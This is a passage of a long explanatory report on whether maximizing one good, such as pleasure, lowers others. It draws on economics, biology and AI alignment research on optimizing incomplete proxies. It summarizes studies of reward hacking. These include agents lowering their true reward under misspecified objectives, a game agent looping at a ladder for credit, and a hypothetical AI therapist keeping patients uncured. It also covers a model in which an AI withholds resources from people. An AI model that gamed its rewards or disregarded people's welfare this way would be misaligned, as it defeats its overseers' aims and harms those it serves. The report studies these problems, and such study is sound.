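Wentworth uses an old story about Soviet nail factories. Officials judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In Wentworth's version, the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines raises the number without affecting size or strength, so a manager who uses the nail count to decide how many machines to run does no harm. Using the nail count to choose a mould is riskier, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller. The machine example assumes that machines have their own budget.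 If the money for them would otherwise have bought better steel, adding machines makes the nails weaker.

Even a smaller mould need not do harm. A mould picked at random might produce giant nails that nobody can use, and shrinking it would improve both number and size. Wentworth thinks real organizations rarely start in such a position. Everyone agrees to changes that improve one measure and harm none, so these soon happen. Changes that help the sales department but lower quality lead to arguments and awkward compromises. After a while only trade-offs remain, so the organization is on the frontier, though not necessarily at a good point on it.

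Wentworth writes that from there, pushing one objective will definitely harm all the others, although with more than two objectives, it must harm at least one of the others but not necessarily all. He is more careful about overall value. A factory that makes too few nails, each to a needlessly high standard, may gain overall by making more, until it passes the best balance of quantity and quality.

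His argument applies better to factories than to people's lives. A factory has sales and quality departments, each tracking its own measure and ready to object. Nobody does this for the separate goods in a person's life, so people may miss easy gains, such as better sleep, for years. If people miss more of these gains than businesses do, a person who starts maximizing pleasure may be able to increase it more before her other goods start to fall.

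An exchange in the comments on the essay shows why the fall can be surprising. One reader proposed a goal of x + y, subject to x² + y² = 2. Starting from the best point, where both values are 1, maximizing x alone raises it to about 1.41 and takes y to zero. The reply was that the values should be allowed to lie inside the circle as well as on its edge. Inside it, raising x while y stays the same always improves the total, which is why x looked worth pursuing. Someone who has always lived inside the edge may have learned, correctly, that more pleasure never reduced anything else she valued, but she can't infer from this what will happen at the edge.

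### Why competing goods can still rise together across people

Welfare goods mostly rise and fall together across people. If pleasure and friendship competed for the same hours in every life, we might instead expect people with more of one to have less of the other. Biologists faced the same puzzle with animals. Animals should have to choose between, for example, having many offspring and living long, but researchers often find no sign of this trade-off when they compare individuals.

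In 1986, van Noordwijk and de Jong explained how this can happen with what biologists call the Y model, named for a single supply that splits into two branches. Individuals differ both in how much they have and in how they divide it. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* uses the model to predict when animals facing both dangers will show a trade-off between the two defences. In the model, the defences are negatively correlated only if individuals vary more in how they divide their resources than in how much they acquire.

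Suppose three people have 4, 8 and 12 free hours each weekend. Each person divides those hours between pleasure and friendship, and every hour yields one unit of the good it is spent on.

| Free hours | Share spent on pleasure | Pleasure | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 50% | 6 | 6 |

Of the three people, the one with the most pleasure also has the most friendship, and the correlation between the two goods is about 0.84. But each person can gain a unit of pleasure only by giving up a unit of friendship. If each had eight hours and divided them in the same proportions as before, they would have 3.2, 4.8 and 4 units of pleasure and 4.8, 3.2 and 4 units of friendship, and the correlation would be −1.

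The sign of the correlation depends on how much people's budgets vary and how much the shares they spend on pleasure vary. Let a be the average budget and V its variance, let b be the average share spent on pleasure and W its variance, and suppose that budgets and shares are independent. The covariance of the two goods is then b(1 − b)V − W(a² + V). Differences in budgets raise the covariance through the first term, while differences in shares lower it through the second. If people average eight free hours with a standard deviation of two, and spend an average of half of them on pleasure, the goods correlate positively as long as the standard deviation of the shares is below about 12 percentage points. Moderate differences in budgets can therefore produce a positive correlation even when each person faces a strict one-for-one trade-off.

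The budget could also be money or energy. In each case, the goods correlate across people because some people have larger budgets, but maximizing pleasure does not enlarge a person's budget. If the person with twelve free hours devotes them all to pleasure, she goes from six units of each good to twelve units of pleasure and none of friendship, whatever the correlation in the population.

Data on animals fit this account but do not establish it. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites two recent meta-analyses. One found that empirical studies comparing individuals often show little or no evidence of trade-offs between such traits. The other looked for trade-offs at the genetic level and found that survival had a positive genetic correlation with other traits overall. Differences in how much individuals acquire may explain these results, but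 it is also possible that some of the expected trade-offs do not exist, and we can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

Negative correlations are no easier to interpret. Growth and reproduction were negatively correlated in oaks, but *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a paper on water fleas, attributes this to the climate's effect on both rather than to competition for the tree's resources. It argues that researchers have to identify the constraint that forces the choice to establish a trade-off. For pleasure and friendship, that would mean finding the resource they share, such as free evenings, and checking whether a person's friendships suffer when she shifts some of it to pleasure.

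## When the sacrifice lowers welfare as a whole

A person can lose friendship and still be better off if the pleasure she gains is worth more to her. The result that every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound therefore does not establish that her welfare falls. Whether it does depends on how much each good contributes to her welfare and how far the neglected goods can fall.

### Four attributes on one budget

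Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example of a content-recommendation system with four attributes, which are revenue, engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, but a system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement reduces diversity and community well-being to zero and ends with a total of about 14.1.

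Suppose the system starts at the best point and shifts resources to revenue and engagement in steps.

| Diversity and well-being (each) | Revenue and engagement (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 16.0 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 |

At the first step, diversity and well-being lose a unit each while revenue and engagement gain 0.83 each, so the total falls by about 0.3. At the last step, revenue and engagement gain only 0.07 each, and the total falls by nearly 1.9.

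Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that starts with high diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might. Say it has six units of each, and two units each of revenue and engagement, for a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, so the system can first use the spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, which brings the total to about 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by cutting diversity and well-being. The total still rises, to 20, as diversity and well-being fall from six units to five. It then drops as they fall further, ending at 14.1.

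### Why the losses outgrow the gains

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the rate at which overall value rises with that attribute, divided by the rate at which resource use rises with it. This is roughly the value gained per extra unit of the resource devoted to that attribute.

In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the best point all four sensitivities are 0.1, so moving resources between attributes gains nothing. When diversity is at 1 and revenue is at 7, their sensitivities are 0.5 and about 0.07, so moving slightly more resources from diversity to revenue destroys seven times as much value as it creates.

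Sensitivity can decline because of diminishing returns, as when a tenth concert in a month adds less to someone's life than the first. It can also decline because each additional unit of the good takes more of the resource, as when she has to travel further for each additional concert worth hearing. Only the second reason applies to the recommendation example, since every unit of revenue adds the same value. In both cases, the pursued good becomes a worse and worse use of the resource, while the neglected good becomes a better one.

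### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. If a condition called compactness holds, maximizing any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings welfare down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far is enough depends on the proxy and that level. If compactness fails, there is an incomplete proxy that someone could maximize without welfare staying below some fixed level.

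Compactness concerns the combinations of goods that the resource limit allows, ignoring the lower bounds, and that give at least some chosen level of welfare. For every such level, the set of these combinations must be closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or push welfare below the chosen level.

By compactness, one of the combinations with at least the chosen welfare has the highest proxy value. Starting from that combination, lowering an unmentioned good a little and using the freed resource for the pursued good raises the proxy above the highest value compatible with the chosen welfare. A maximizer will eventually pass that value too, and welfare must then be below the chosen level. The argument works only if the unmentioned good can be lowered, which is why the theorem includes a condition on its lower bound.

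Compactness fails in the example from Neth in which x + y can be at most 5 and welfare is x + 2y. Each unit of x given up yields one unit of y, which adds twice as much to welfare. If x had no lower bound, someone could continue this exchange forever, and her welfare would keep rising because neither sensitivity ever changes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also list conditions that together guarantee compactness. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, restates them: the resources needed to raise one attribute and the benefit of raising it don't depend on the levels of the others, every unit of an attribute takes at least some minimum amount of resources, and returns diminish towards zero. The first condition is doubtful for welfare goods. On Parfit's composite view, for example, pleasure is worth little without something worthwhile to take pleasure in. But compactness may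 hold even if the conditions fail, because they are sufficient and not necessary.

The recommendation example doesn't quite fit the theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance. The theorem requires resource use to rise with every attribute, but a sum of squares rises only above zero. Pushing diversity to −3 would use as much of the resource as raising it to 3, so a system that maximizes revenue plus engagement would lower diversity only to zero, even if diversity had no lower bound. The loss is about 5.9 units, however low the bound.

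### Neth's two objections

Neth objects that the theorem covers only cases where the lower bounds are low enough, and they might not be. His example of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, yet maximizing happiness lowers the total for someone who starts with three units of each and slightly raises it for someone who starts with two.

Beauty cannot fall below zero, which protects the person who starts at two. Suppose it could, with negative values representing ugliness.

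| Lower bound for beauty | Final happiness | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never quite reach 4.33, however much beauty she gives up, so nearly all of the additional sacrifice is wasted. If the lower bound is below about −0.26, she ends up worse off than she began.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of welfare with a lowest possible value. If welfare cannot fall below some level, then every combination the resource limit allows has at least that much welfare, including those in which some good is as far below zero as we like. The set of allowed combinations therefore has no lower bound, so it isn't compact. But a person can surely be harmed by maximizing the wrong thing even if there is a limit to how bad a life can get.

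To show this, he replaces the total t = x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which always lies between 0 and 1. This changes the numbers but not the ranking of any two combinations. The best point is still about 3.32 units of each good, and maximizing happiness from three units of each still lowers welfare, from about 0.998 to 0.986. But compactness now fails, so whether the theorem applies can depend on the scale we use for welfare, even when we agree completely about which lives are better.

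### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that at every best feasible point, at least one unmentioned good be above its lower bound. Since maximizing the proxy drives all the unmentioned goods to their lower bounds, it can't lead to a best point. Neth compares the goods to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would give something even to parties absent from the negotiation.

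Happiness and beauty meet this condition, because the best point has about 3.32 units of beauty. The example with x + 2y does not, because its best point has no x. Neth also describes a case that satisfies compactness but not Minimal Balance. To put this in terms of happiness and beauty, suppose beauty uses eight times as much of the resource as before and happiness counts double. The best feasible point then has no beauty, so even a person who cared about beauty would do best by pursuing happiness alone.

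Minimal Balance implies only that someone who maximizes one good has less welfare than she could have had. She may still end up better off than she started, as the person with two units of each good does.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some unmentioned good start above its lower bound, and that every feasible point where that good is at its lower bound be worse than the start. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than when she began. A start with three units each of happiness and beauty meets the condition, because it totals 6 and no feasible combination without beauty totals more than about 4.25. A start with two units of each does not, because it totals only 4.

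The condition is stricter than necessary when a maximizer neglects several goods. In the recommendation example, one start has a total of 16. With no diversity, the other three attributes can total about 17.3, so diversity fails the test, and well-being fails it for the same reason. Yet maximizing revenue and engagement lowers the total to 14.1, because diversity and well-being both end at zero. Comparing the start with the points where every unmentioned good is at its lower bound would catch this case.

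Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to establish. If any life without friends would be worse than the one a woman has now, it takes little further argument to show that she shouldn't maximize something that removes all her friends. The advantage of Actual Balance is that she can check it without measuring welfare, by ranking her present life against the friendless lives open to her. Compactness, by contrast, depends on the numbers assigned to these lives. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are.

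None of these conditions determines how total welfare changes along the way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in AI systems, lists four patterns that can appear when a system maximizes an imperfect proxy: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. In Neth's example, changing only the starting point can produce the first three, if the maximizer doesn't waste beauty. Total welfare rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25 if there are two units of each good at the start. It falls immediately if there are four units of happiness and two of beauty, and only rises if there are two units of happiness and no beauty.

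A loss of welfare might be worth accepting even when it is certain. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the welfare at the best feasible point minus the welfare at the point where the proxy is highest, which is about 2.4 in his example. If working out and tracking everything that matters would lower a person's welfare by more than 2.4 units, through lost time and worry for instance, she would do better to pursue happiness alone.

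### Objectives that include everything but weigh it wrongly

A person who counts all her goods can still end up at the worst point on the frontier. Cross and colleagues proved that in a bounded feasible set, every frontier point is the best one for some objective that includes all her goods, though possibly with the wrong weights. By their Theorem 6.1, unlimited optimization of such an objective is guaranteed to bring welfare down to a given level only if some frontier point has welfare that low, so wrong weights can't lead to anything worse than the worst point on the frontier.

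In the recommendation example, that point has ten units of one attribute and none of the others, for a total of 10. This is lower than the 14.1 that results from ignoring two attributes. An objective that counts all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others leads to about 9.9 units of revenue and about one unit of each other attribute, for a total of 12.8. Once revenue has more than about 6.5 times the weight of each other attribute, an objective that counts all four produces a lower total than one that weighs revenue and engagement equally and omits the rest.

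The worst point on the frontier is usually not the worst feasible point. In Cross and colleagues' example, a restaurant with no customer satisfaction left still serves as many meals as its budget allows. A restaurant that wasted its budget could have unhappy customers and also serve few meals. Wrong weights could produce the worst feasible outcome only if the feasible set had a point from which no attribute could rise or fall unless another moved the opposite way. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not very natural.

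To estimate how likely harmful objectives are, rather than just show that they exist, Cross and colleagues would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. Machine-learning systems seem to favour simple functions, but how probable this makes any particular objective depends on how one defines simplicity.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained AI agents on nine imperfect versions of a true reward. Some versions included the right aims but weighted them wrongly, such as a traffic-control reward that gave the wrong weight to smooth driving relative to short journeys. Others measured an aim in the wrong way or over too narrow a range. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell. The researchers constructed these cases, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often such errors do harm in general.

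*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies objectives that mix what someone values for its own sake with what is valuable because of what it leads to. For example, money may matter to a man only for what it buys, while his objective gives it a little weight of its own. The paper describes a simple environment in which even a slight mixture of this kind leads to severe misalignment.

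Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that nearly any fixed objective based on outcomes ends in catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. By catastrophe they mean doing worse than a threshold that lies between the value of acting with no knowledge and the much lower value of competently pursuing an unrelated goal. To stay above this threshold, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people value, and this minimum grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about. For example, the objective must contain more than two million bits if the threshold is 0.5, the unrelated goal yields about 0.01, and even a capable agent has, on average, at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any given outcome.

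Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent of one another. This is a poor description of a person planning her life, because someone who knows that losing one close friend was bad for her can infer a good deal about losing another. The bound therefore gives little reason to think that most mistaken plans for a life end in disaster.

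### How low friendship and health can fall

According to hedonism, nobody can lower her welfare by successfully maximizing her own lifetime pleasure, because friendship and health matter only for the pleasure they bring and the pain they prevent, and the maximizer has already counted both. Minimal Balance and Actual Balance can therefore hold only if friendship or health contributes to welfare in some other way, as on an objective-list theory, or on a desire theory if the person wants them for their own sake.

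If they do, the lower bound matters, because a person can lose only as much welfare as separates her present level from the lowest level she could reach. Where we put zero on the scale makes no difference. For friendship, the lowest level might be having no friends. A man with one distant acquaintance would then have little to lose, and enough pleasure could easily make up for it. But if betrayal and abusive relationships are bad in themselves, his welfare from friendship can fall well below the level of having no friends, and he could lose far more.

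Objective-list theorists have no settled answer. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014), Shelly Kagan asks what lowers well-being in the way that knowledge raises it, and notes that the answer is far from obvious. Candidates include false belief and ignorance. Some philosophers hold that false beliefs and bad relationships lower well-being at most indirectly, by causing pain or getting in the way of real goods. If they are right, knowledge and friendship have shallow lower bounds. Health is different because severe illness can cause years of pain, which nearly every theory counts as bad in itself.

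How the goods combine also matters. So far this report has mostly treated welfare as a sum, which allows enough of one good to make up for having none of another. The United Nations faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which scores countries on health, education and income. Anand (2018) recounts in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that the index originally used the ordinary average of the three scores, but switched in 2010 to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country scoring 0.6 on everything and one scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 both average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and about 0.42.

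The economist William Easterly and his colleague Laura Freschi objected that the new HDI formula made Africa look much worse than it should. The index's designers replied in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us about Africa* that they wanted improvements to count for more where a country had less.

Whether maximizing one good raises or lowers a single person's welfare can depend on how the goods are combined. When someone with two units each of happiness and beauty maximizes happiness, the sum of the two rises from 4 to 4.25, but their geometric mean falls from 2 to 0. If welfare were the geometric mean of friendship and other goods, no amount of pleasure could make up for having no friends. That seems too strong, since a hermit's life can be worth living. It is more plausible that each further loss of friendship is harder to make up for than the one before.

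## How much of a good survives as a means to another

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply to a good that saves more of the resource than it uses, and health is often such a good, at least up to a point. A woman who sleeps and exercises enough has fewer free hours, but she may enjoy them so much more that her total pleasure is higher. Cutting back on exercise would give her more time but less pleasure, so even if she cared only about pleasure, she would keep some of her health. Health and pleasure are then complements in production, meaning one makes the other easier to obtain.

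### A sixteen-hour day

Suppose a person is awake for 16 hours and spends s of them on her health and the rest on pleasure. If she spends no time on health, each hour of pleasure yields one unit. Each hour on health raises that yield by c, so her total pleasure is (16 − s)(1 + cs).

Time spent on health leaves less time for pleasure but makes every remaining hour more pleasant. If she spends no time on health and then moves a little time to it, she loses one unit of pleasure per hour moved and gains 16c, so the change raises her total pleasure only if c is greater than 1/16. In that case, her pleasure is highest when she spends s = 8 − 1/(2c) hours on health. Otherwise, it is highest at s = 0.

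| c | Hours on health | Hours on pleasure | Pleasure per hour | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 12 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |

When c is 1/16, health still makes every hour more pleasant, but not by enough to make up for the time it takes. She never spends more than eight hours on health, however large c is.

The proof fails when she starts with no health and 16 units of pleasure, with c at 1/4. Spending one hour on health would let her get the same 16 units in 12.8 hours instead of 16, saving 3.2 hours. The proof depends on her freeing up time by lowering her health, but here raising it frees up time. This stops being true at six hours, where a little more time on health saves only as much time as it takes.

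Maximizing pleasure can therefore raise or lower a person's health, depending on how much time they already spend on it. With c at 1/4, someone who spends two hours a day on health and someone who spends ten both get 21 units of pleasure. If they maximize pleasure, both move to six hours and get 25 units, which makes the first person healthier and the second, perhaps an amateur athlete, less healthy.

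So an unpursued good survives only up to the point where a little more of it would take away as much of the pursued good as it added. That is less than the person would want if she cared about it at all for its own sake. If the health from each hour were worth one unit of pleasure to her in itself, her best choice would be eight hours, not six. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that developers reward for only some aspects of their work. An unrewarded aspect can "free-ride" on effort that the system puts into a related, rewarded one, but unless the relation is perfect, the system still puts too little effort into some unrewarded aspects.

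Economists' standard model of health as a means comes from Michael Grossman's 1972 paper *On the Concept of Health Capital and the Demand for Health*, which treats health as a durable stock that produces healthy time, declines with age and grows with investment. Galiani's *Is Your Health a Choice?* explains a version that ignores the pleasure of feeling well. In that version, the return on one more unit of health is the extra healthy time it provides, multiplied by the value of an hour and divided by the cost of the unit. If the value of a man's time halves, perhaps because he retires, the return on his health also halves, even if he enjoys feeling well as much as ever.

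The size of c in real lives is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether positive emotion also improves health and whether some advantages tend to lead to others.

### Cheaper substitutes

Even this limited protection disappears if something else raises pleasure as much in less time. Suppose c is 1/4 and a drug raises pleasure to 2.5 units per hour, as six hours on health would, and that health adds nothing further once she takes it. If she has to work an hour a day to pay for the drug, she has 15 hours left for pleasure, which give her 37.5 units. Her time on health falls from six hours to zero. She would gain by switching as long as she could pay for the drug with less than six hours of work a day. If health still added to the drug's effect, she would spend two and a half hours a day on health.

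*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives two cases of this kind. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion, the part that supplies energy in most complex cells, after acquiring a chemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

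Mohseni mainly asks whether an advanced AI would keep people well off because it needed them. In the model, the AI is fully productive only if people receive at least a certain share of all resources. Otherwise its productivity drops to a fraction θ of its maximum. Suppose the share is a tenth, and the AI gives no weight to people's welfare and can dictate the terms. It produces 0.9 of its maximum if it gives people the tenth, and θ of its maximum if it gives them nothing. So it gives them the tenth if θ is below 0.9, and nothing if θ is above 0.9. A more capable AI would make the same choice, because greater capability multiplies both amounts equally. People's share drops to nothing all at once, whereas in the sixteen-hour day, time on health shrinks gradually as c falls.

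People can also bargain for more than the minimum, but Mohseni shows that whether they get it depends on who else can supply the same thing. If any one of several identical groups could supply it, each ends up with no more than it would have had without an agreement. Something similar may be true of friendship. If a man sees friends only because he enjoys concerts more in company, he needs someone to go with, but it doesn't matter who, so he may always have company and still let every one of his friendships lapse.

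### Complements in value

Goods can also be complements in value, meaning that more of one makes additional units of the other contribute more to a person's welfare. On Parfit's composite view, for example, pleasure is worth more when a person takes it in something worthwhile. This does not protect an unpursued good, because someone who maximizes pleasure considers only how much pleasure she gets, not how much it is worth to her.

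Suppose the woman's welfare is the geometric mean of her pleasure and her hours on health. If c is zero, maximizing pleasure gives her 16 units of pleasure and no health, so her welfare is zero, whereas eight hours on each would give her a welfare of 8. If c is 1/4, maximizing pleasure gives her 25 units of pleasure and six hours on health, for a welfare of about 12.2, which is close to the maximum of about 14.5. The two goods are complements in value in both cases, but maximizing pleasure leaves her some health only when health also helps produce pleasure.

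### The multitask model

The same distinction appears in the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model to show that pay for measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones. In the model, a worker adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more, called the marginal cost, equals what it earns.

How a reward for one task affects effort on another depends on how the tasks interact in the worker's costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers it. Let C₁₂ be the rate at which effort on task 1 raises the marginal cost of effort on task 2, and let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be the rates at which effort on each task raises its own marginal cost. Holmström and Milgrom's equations imply that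 a small increase in the reward for task 1 changes effort on task 2 by −C₁₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²) per unit of extra reward. The model's assumptions make the denominator positive, so effort on task 2 falls if the tasks are substitutes (C₁₂ > 0) and rises if they are complements (C₁₂ < 0).

Holmström and Milgrom's main example is a teacher whose school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. Suppose she puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of t₂. Her total cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂, so C₁₂ is k.

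| Reward for basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking if k = ½ | Effort on higher-order thinking if k = −½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.67 |

The tasks might be substitutes because they compete for the same lesson time, or complements if it is much easier to teach reasoning to children who read fluently.

A worker's response to incentives does not depend on whether the tasks are complements in value to the employer. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate this with a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing to her. If the contractor can shift effort freely between speed and these qualities, any bonus for finishing on time leads him to put all his effort into speed. She does better to pay a fixed fee, because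 he is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway and does not mind how he divides it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this result to self-driving cars. Rewarding a car for arriving quickly is fairly easy, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard. They suggest that designers may need to weaken the reward for speed to keep it from outweighing the less reliable reward for cooperation.

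### An experiment with teachers' pay

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) tested whether rewarding teachers for results in some subjects harms learning in others. The study randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, to three equal groups. In the first, teachers could earn bonuses for their own pupils' gains in mathematics and language. In the second, bonuses depended on the whole school's gains. The third had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of a teacher's yearly salary.

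After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. Interviews and classroom observations suggested that teachers had taught more, and more effectively, when they were at school, but had not come to school more often.

Complementarity is one possible explanation, since a child who reads better can learn more from a science book. Many of these teachers may also have been able to work harder. An earlier national study found that a quarter of India's primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. If a bonus gets an idle teacher to teach, every subject can improve even if none of them helps the others.

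The science and social studies results are also test scores, so they don't measure whether curiosity or creativity rose or fell. In a similar experiment in Kenya, scores rose while the bonuses lasted, but pupils did not keep their gains afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that teachers had sacrificed lasting learning to raise short-term scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution that the effects of almost all educational programmes fade once the programmes end.

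### When a means is treated as an end

People can also make the opposite mistake and value a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A common method of training AI systems on people's choices does not distinguish between these reasons, so the system can learn to treat a step towards a goal as a goal in itself.

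The paper's formal example has three states, which we can think of as stages in a man's life. An ordinary week is worth 0 to him. Occasionally he is offered a miserable but well-paid job, where each week is worth −1. A week's pay buys a week's holiday worth 100, after which he returns to ordinary life and waits an average of 100 weeks for another such job. If he always takes the job for a week and then goes on holiday, his weeks are worth about 0.97 on average.

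Suppose he comes to value earning money for its own sake, and scores a week in the job at 1 instead of −1. By his scoring, working and then going on holiday averages about 0.99 a week, while staying in the job averages 1, so he never leaves. Because he overrates the job by two points a week, he misses every future holiday, each worth 100, and his weeks are really worth −1, the worst average he could have.

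The paper identifies two features that make this possible. The real goal is hard to repeat often, while a step towards it is easy to repeat and worth much less in itself than an average week. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI system that had learned its rewards from people stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because those rewards gave it credit for getting that far. The paper also imagines an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist might repeat this exercise forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. The theorem covers only the three-state example.

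A similar mistake does almost no harm in the sixteen-hour day. If c is 1/4 and the woman wrongly counts the health from each hour as worth 0.1 units of pleasure in itself, she spends 12 minutes too long on health and loses about a hundredth of a unit of pleasure. Each extra hour on health adds less to her total pleasure than the one before, so she soon stops, but the man's score for another week in the job stays the same however long he has been there, so he never has a reason to leave.

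## Whether positive emotion produces health, relationships and achievement

In the sixteen-hour day, a pleasure-maximizer spent some time on her health because it produced pleasure. Pleasure may also produce health, friendships and achievement. If people who feel good catch fewer colds, make friends more easily and work better, someone who maximizes pleasure may gain all three without giving them any weight. Correlations alone can't settle whether this happens, because good health, close friends and a good job can also make people cheerful.

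### The 2005 review

Lyubomirsky, King and Diener (2005), in *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect*, argued that happiness both causes success and results from it. They combined results from 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people. They defined success as doing well at whatever one's culture values, chiefly work, relationships and health, and happiness as feeling positive emotions often. Intensity matters much less to happiness, because people who call themselves happy feel mild or moderate pleasure most of the time and don't seem to feel intense pleasure often.

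The review uses three kinds of evidence. Cross-sectional studies measure happiness and success at the same time. Longitudinal studies measure happiness first and the outcome days, months or years later. In experiments, researchers improve some people's mood, for example with a comedy clip, a small gift or candy, and compare their behaviour with other people's. A laboratory session is too short to change anyone's marriage or career, so they measure behaviour that might lead to success, such as helping or talking to strangers.

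The table gives the average correlation for each kind of evidence, with the average weighted by sample size in brackets. The review pools the longitudinal studies of helping and creativity.

| Outcome | Cross-sectional | Longitudinal | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.27 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.05) | none |
| Social relationships | 0.27 (0.15) | 0.21 (0.19) | none |
| Health | 0.32 (0.32) | 0.18 (0.09) | none |
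| Physical well-being and coping | 0.29 (0.31) | 0.27 (0.15) | 0.38 (0.34) |
| Sociability and activity | 0.33 (0.37) | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.51 (0.49) |
| Helping | 0.32 (0.35) | 0.18 (0.06), pooled | 0.43 (0.37) |
| Creativity and problem solving | 0.26 (0.24) | 0.18 (0.06), pooled | 0.25 (0.16) |

Lyubomirsky and colleagues called this strong but not conclusive evidence that happiness often leads to success. The longitudinal figures for work and health look much weaker when weighted by sample size, and many of the longitudinal studies did not control for how healthy or successful people already were. The experiments avoid that problem, but many of them compared happy people with sad people, so the differences may only show that sadness makes people less helpful or sociable. Some did use a neutral group, including one with 90 people in which those who found a dime were more likely to help someone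 afterwards (a correlation of 0.28).

The best test would be to raise people's happiness for months and see what happens to their health, relationships and achievement. In 2005 the reviewers knew of no study that had done this.

### Broaden-and-build

The review relies on a mechanism that the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed. As *Going beyond psychopathology* explains it, fear makes people want to escape and anger makes them want to attack, which helps them act quickly in danger. Positive emotions broaden the range of things people think of doing, though they have no such immediate use. Joy makes people want to play, and interest makes them want to explore. While playing and exploring, they build skills, knowledge and friendships that they still have when the mood has passed and trouble comes.

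Lyubomirsky and colleagues extended this to people who are happy most of the time. Such people are more often in a mood that leads them to take on new goals, and they can draw on what they built during earlier good moods. If that is right, some benefits of happiness should remain even when a usually happy person feels bad.

Researchers have tested whether positive emotion changes what people feel like doing by broadening their attention. If so, broadening attention by other means should also change what they feel like doing. *Low Arousing Positive Affect Broadens Visual Attention and Alters the Thought-Action Repertoire* reports that a calm, pleasant mood broadened visual attention and changed what people felt like doing, but broadened visual attention on its own did not change what they felt like doing. The theory could still be right, because visual attention is a narrow stand-in for open-minded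 thinking, but a good mood may change people's inclinations in some other way.

### Colds

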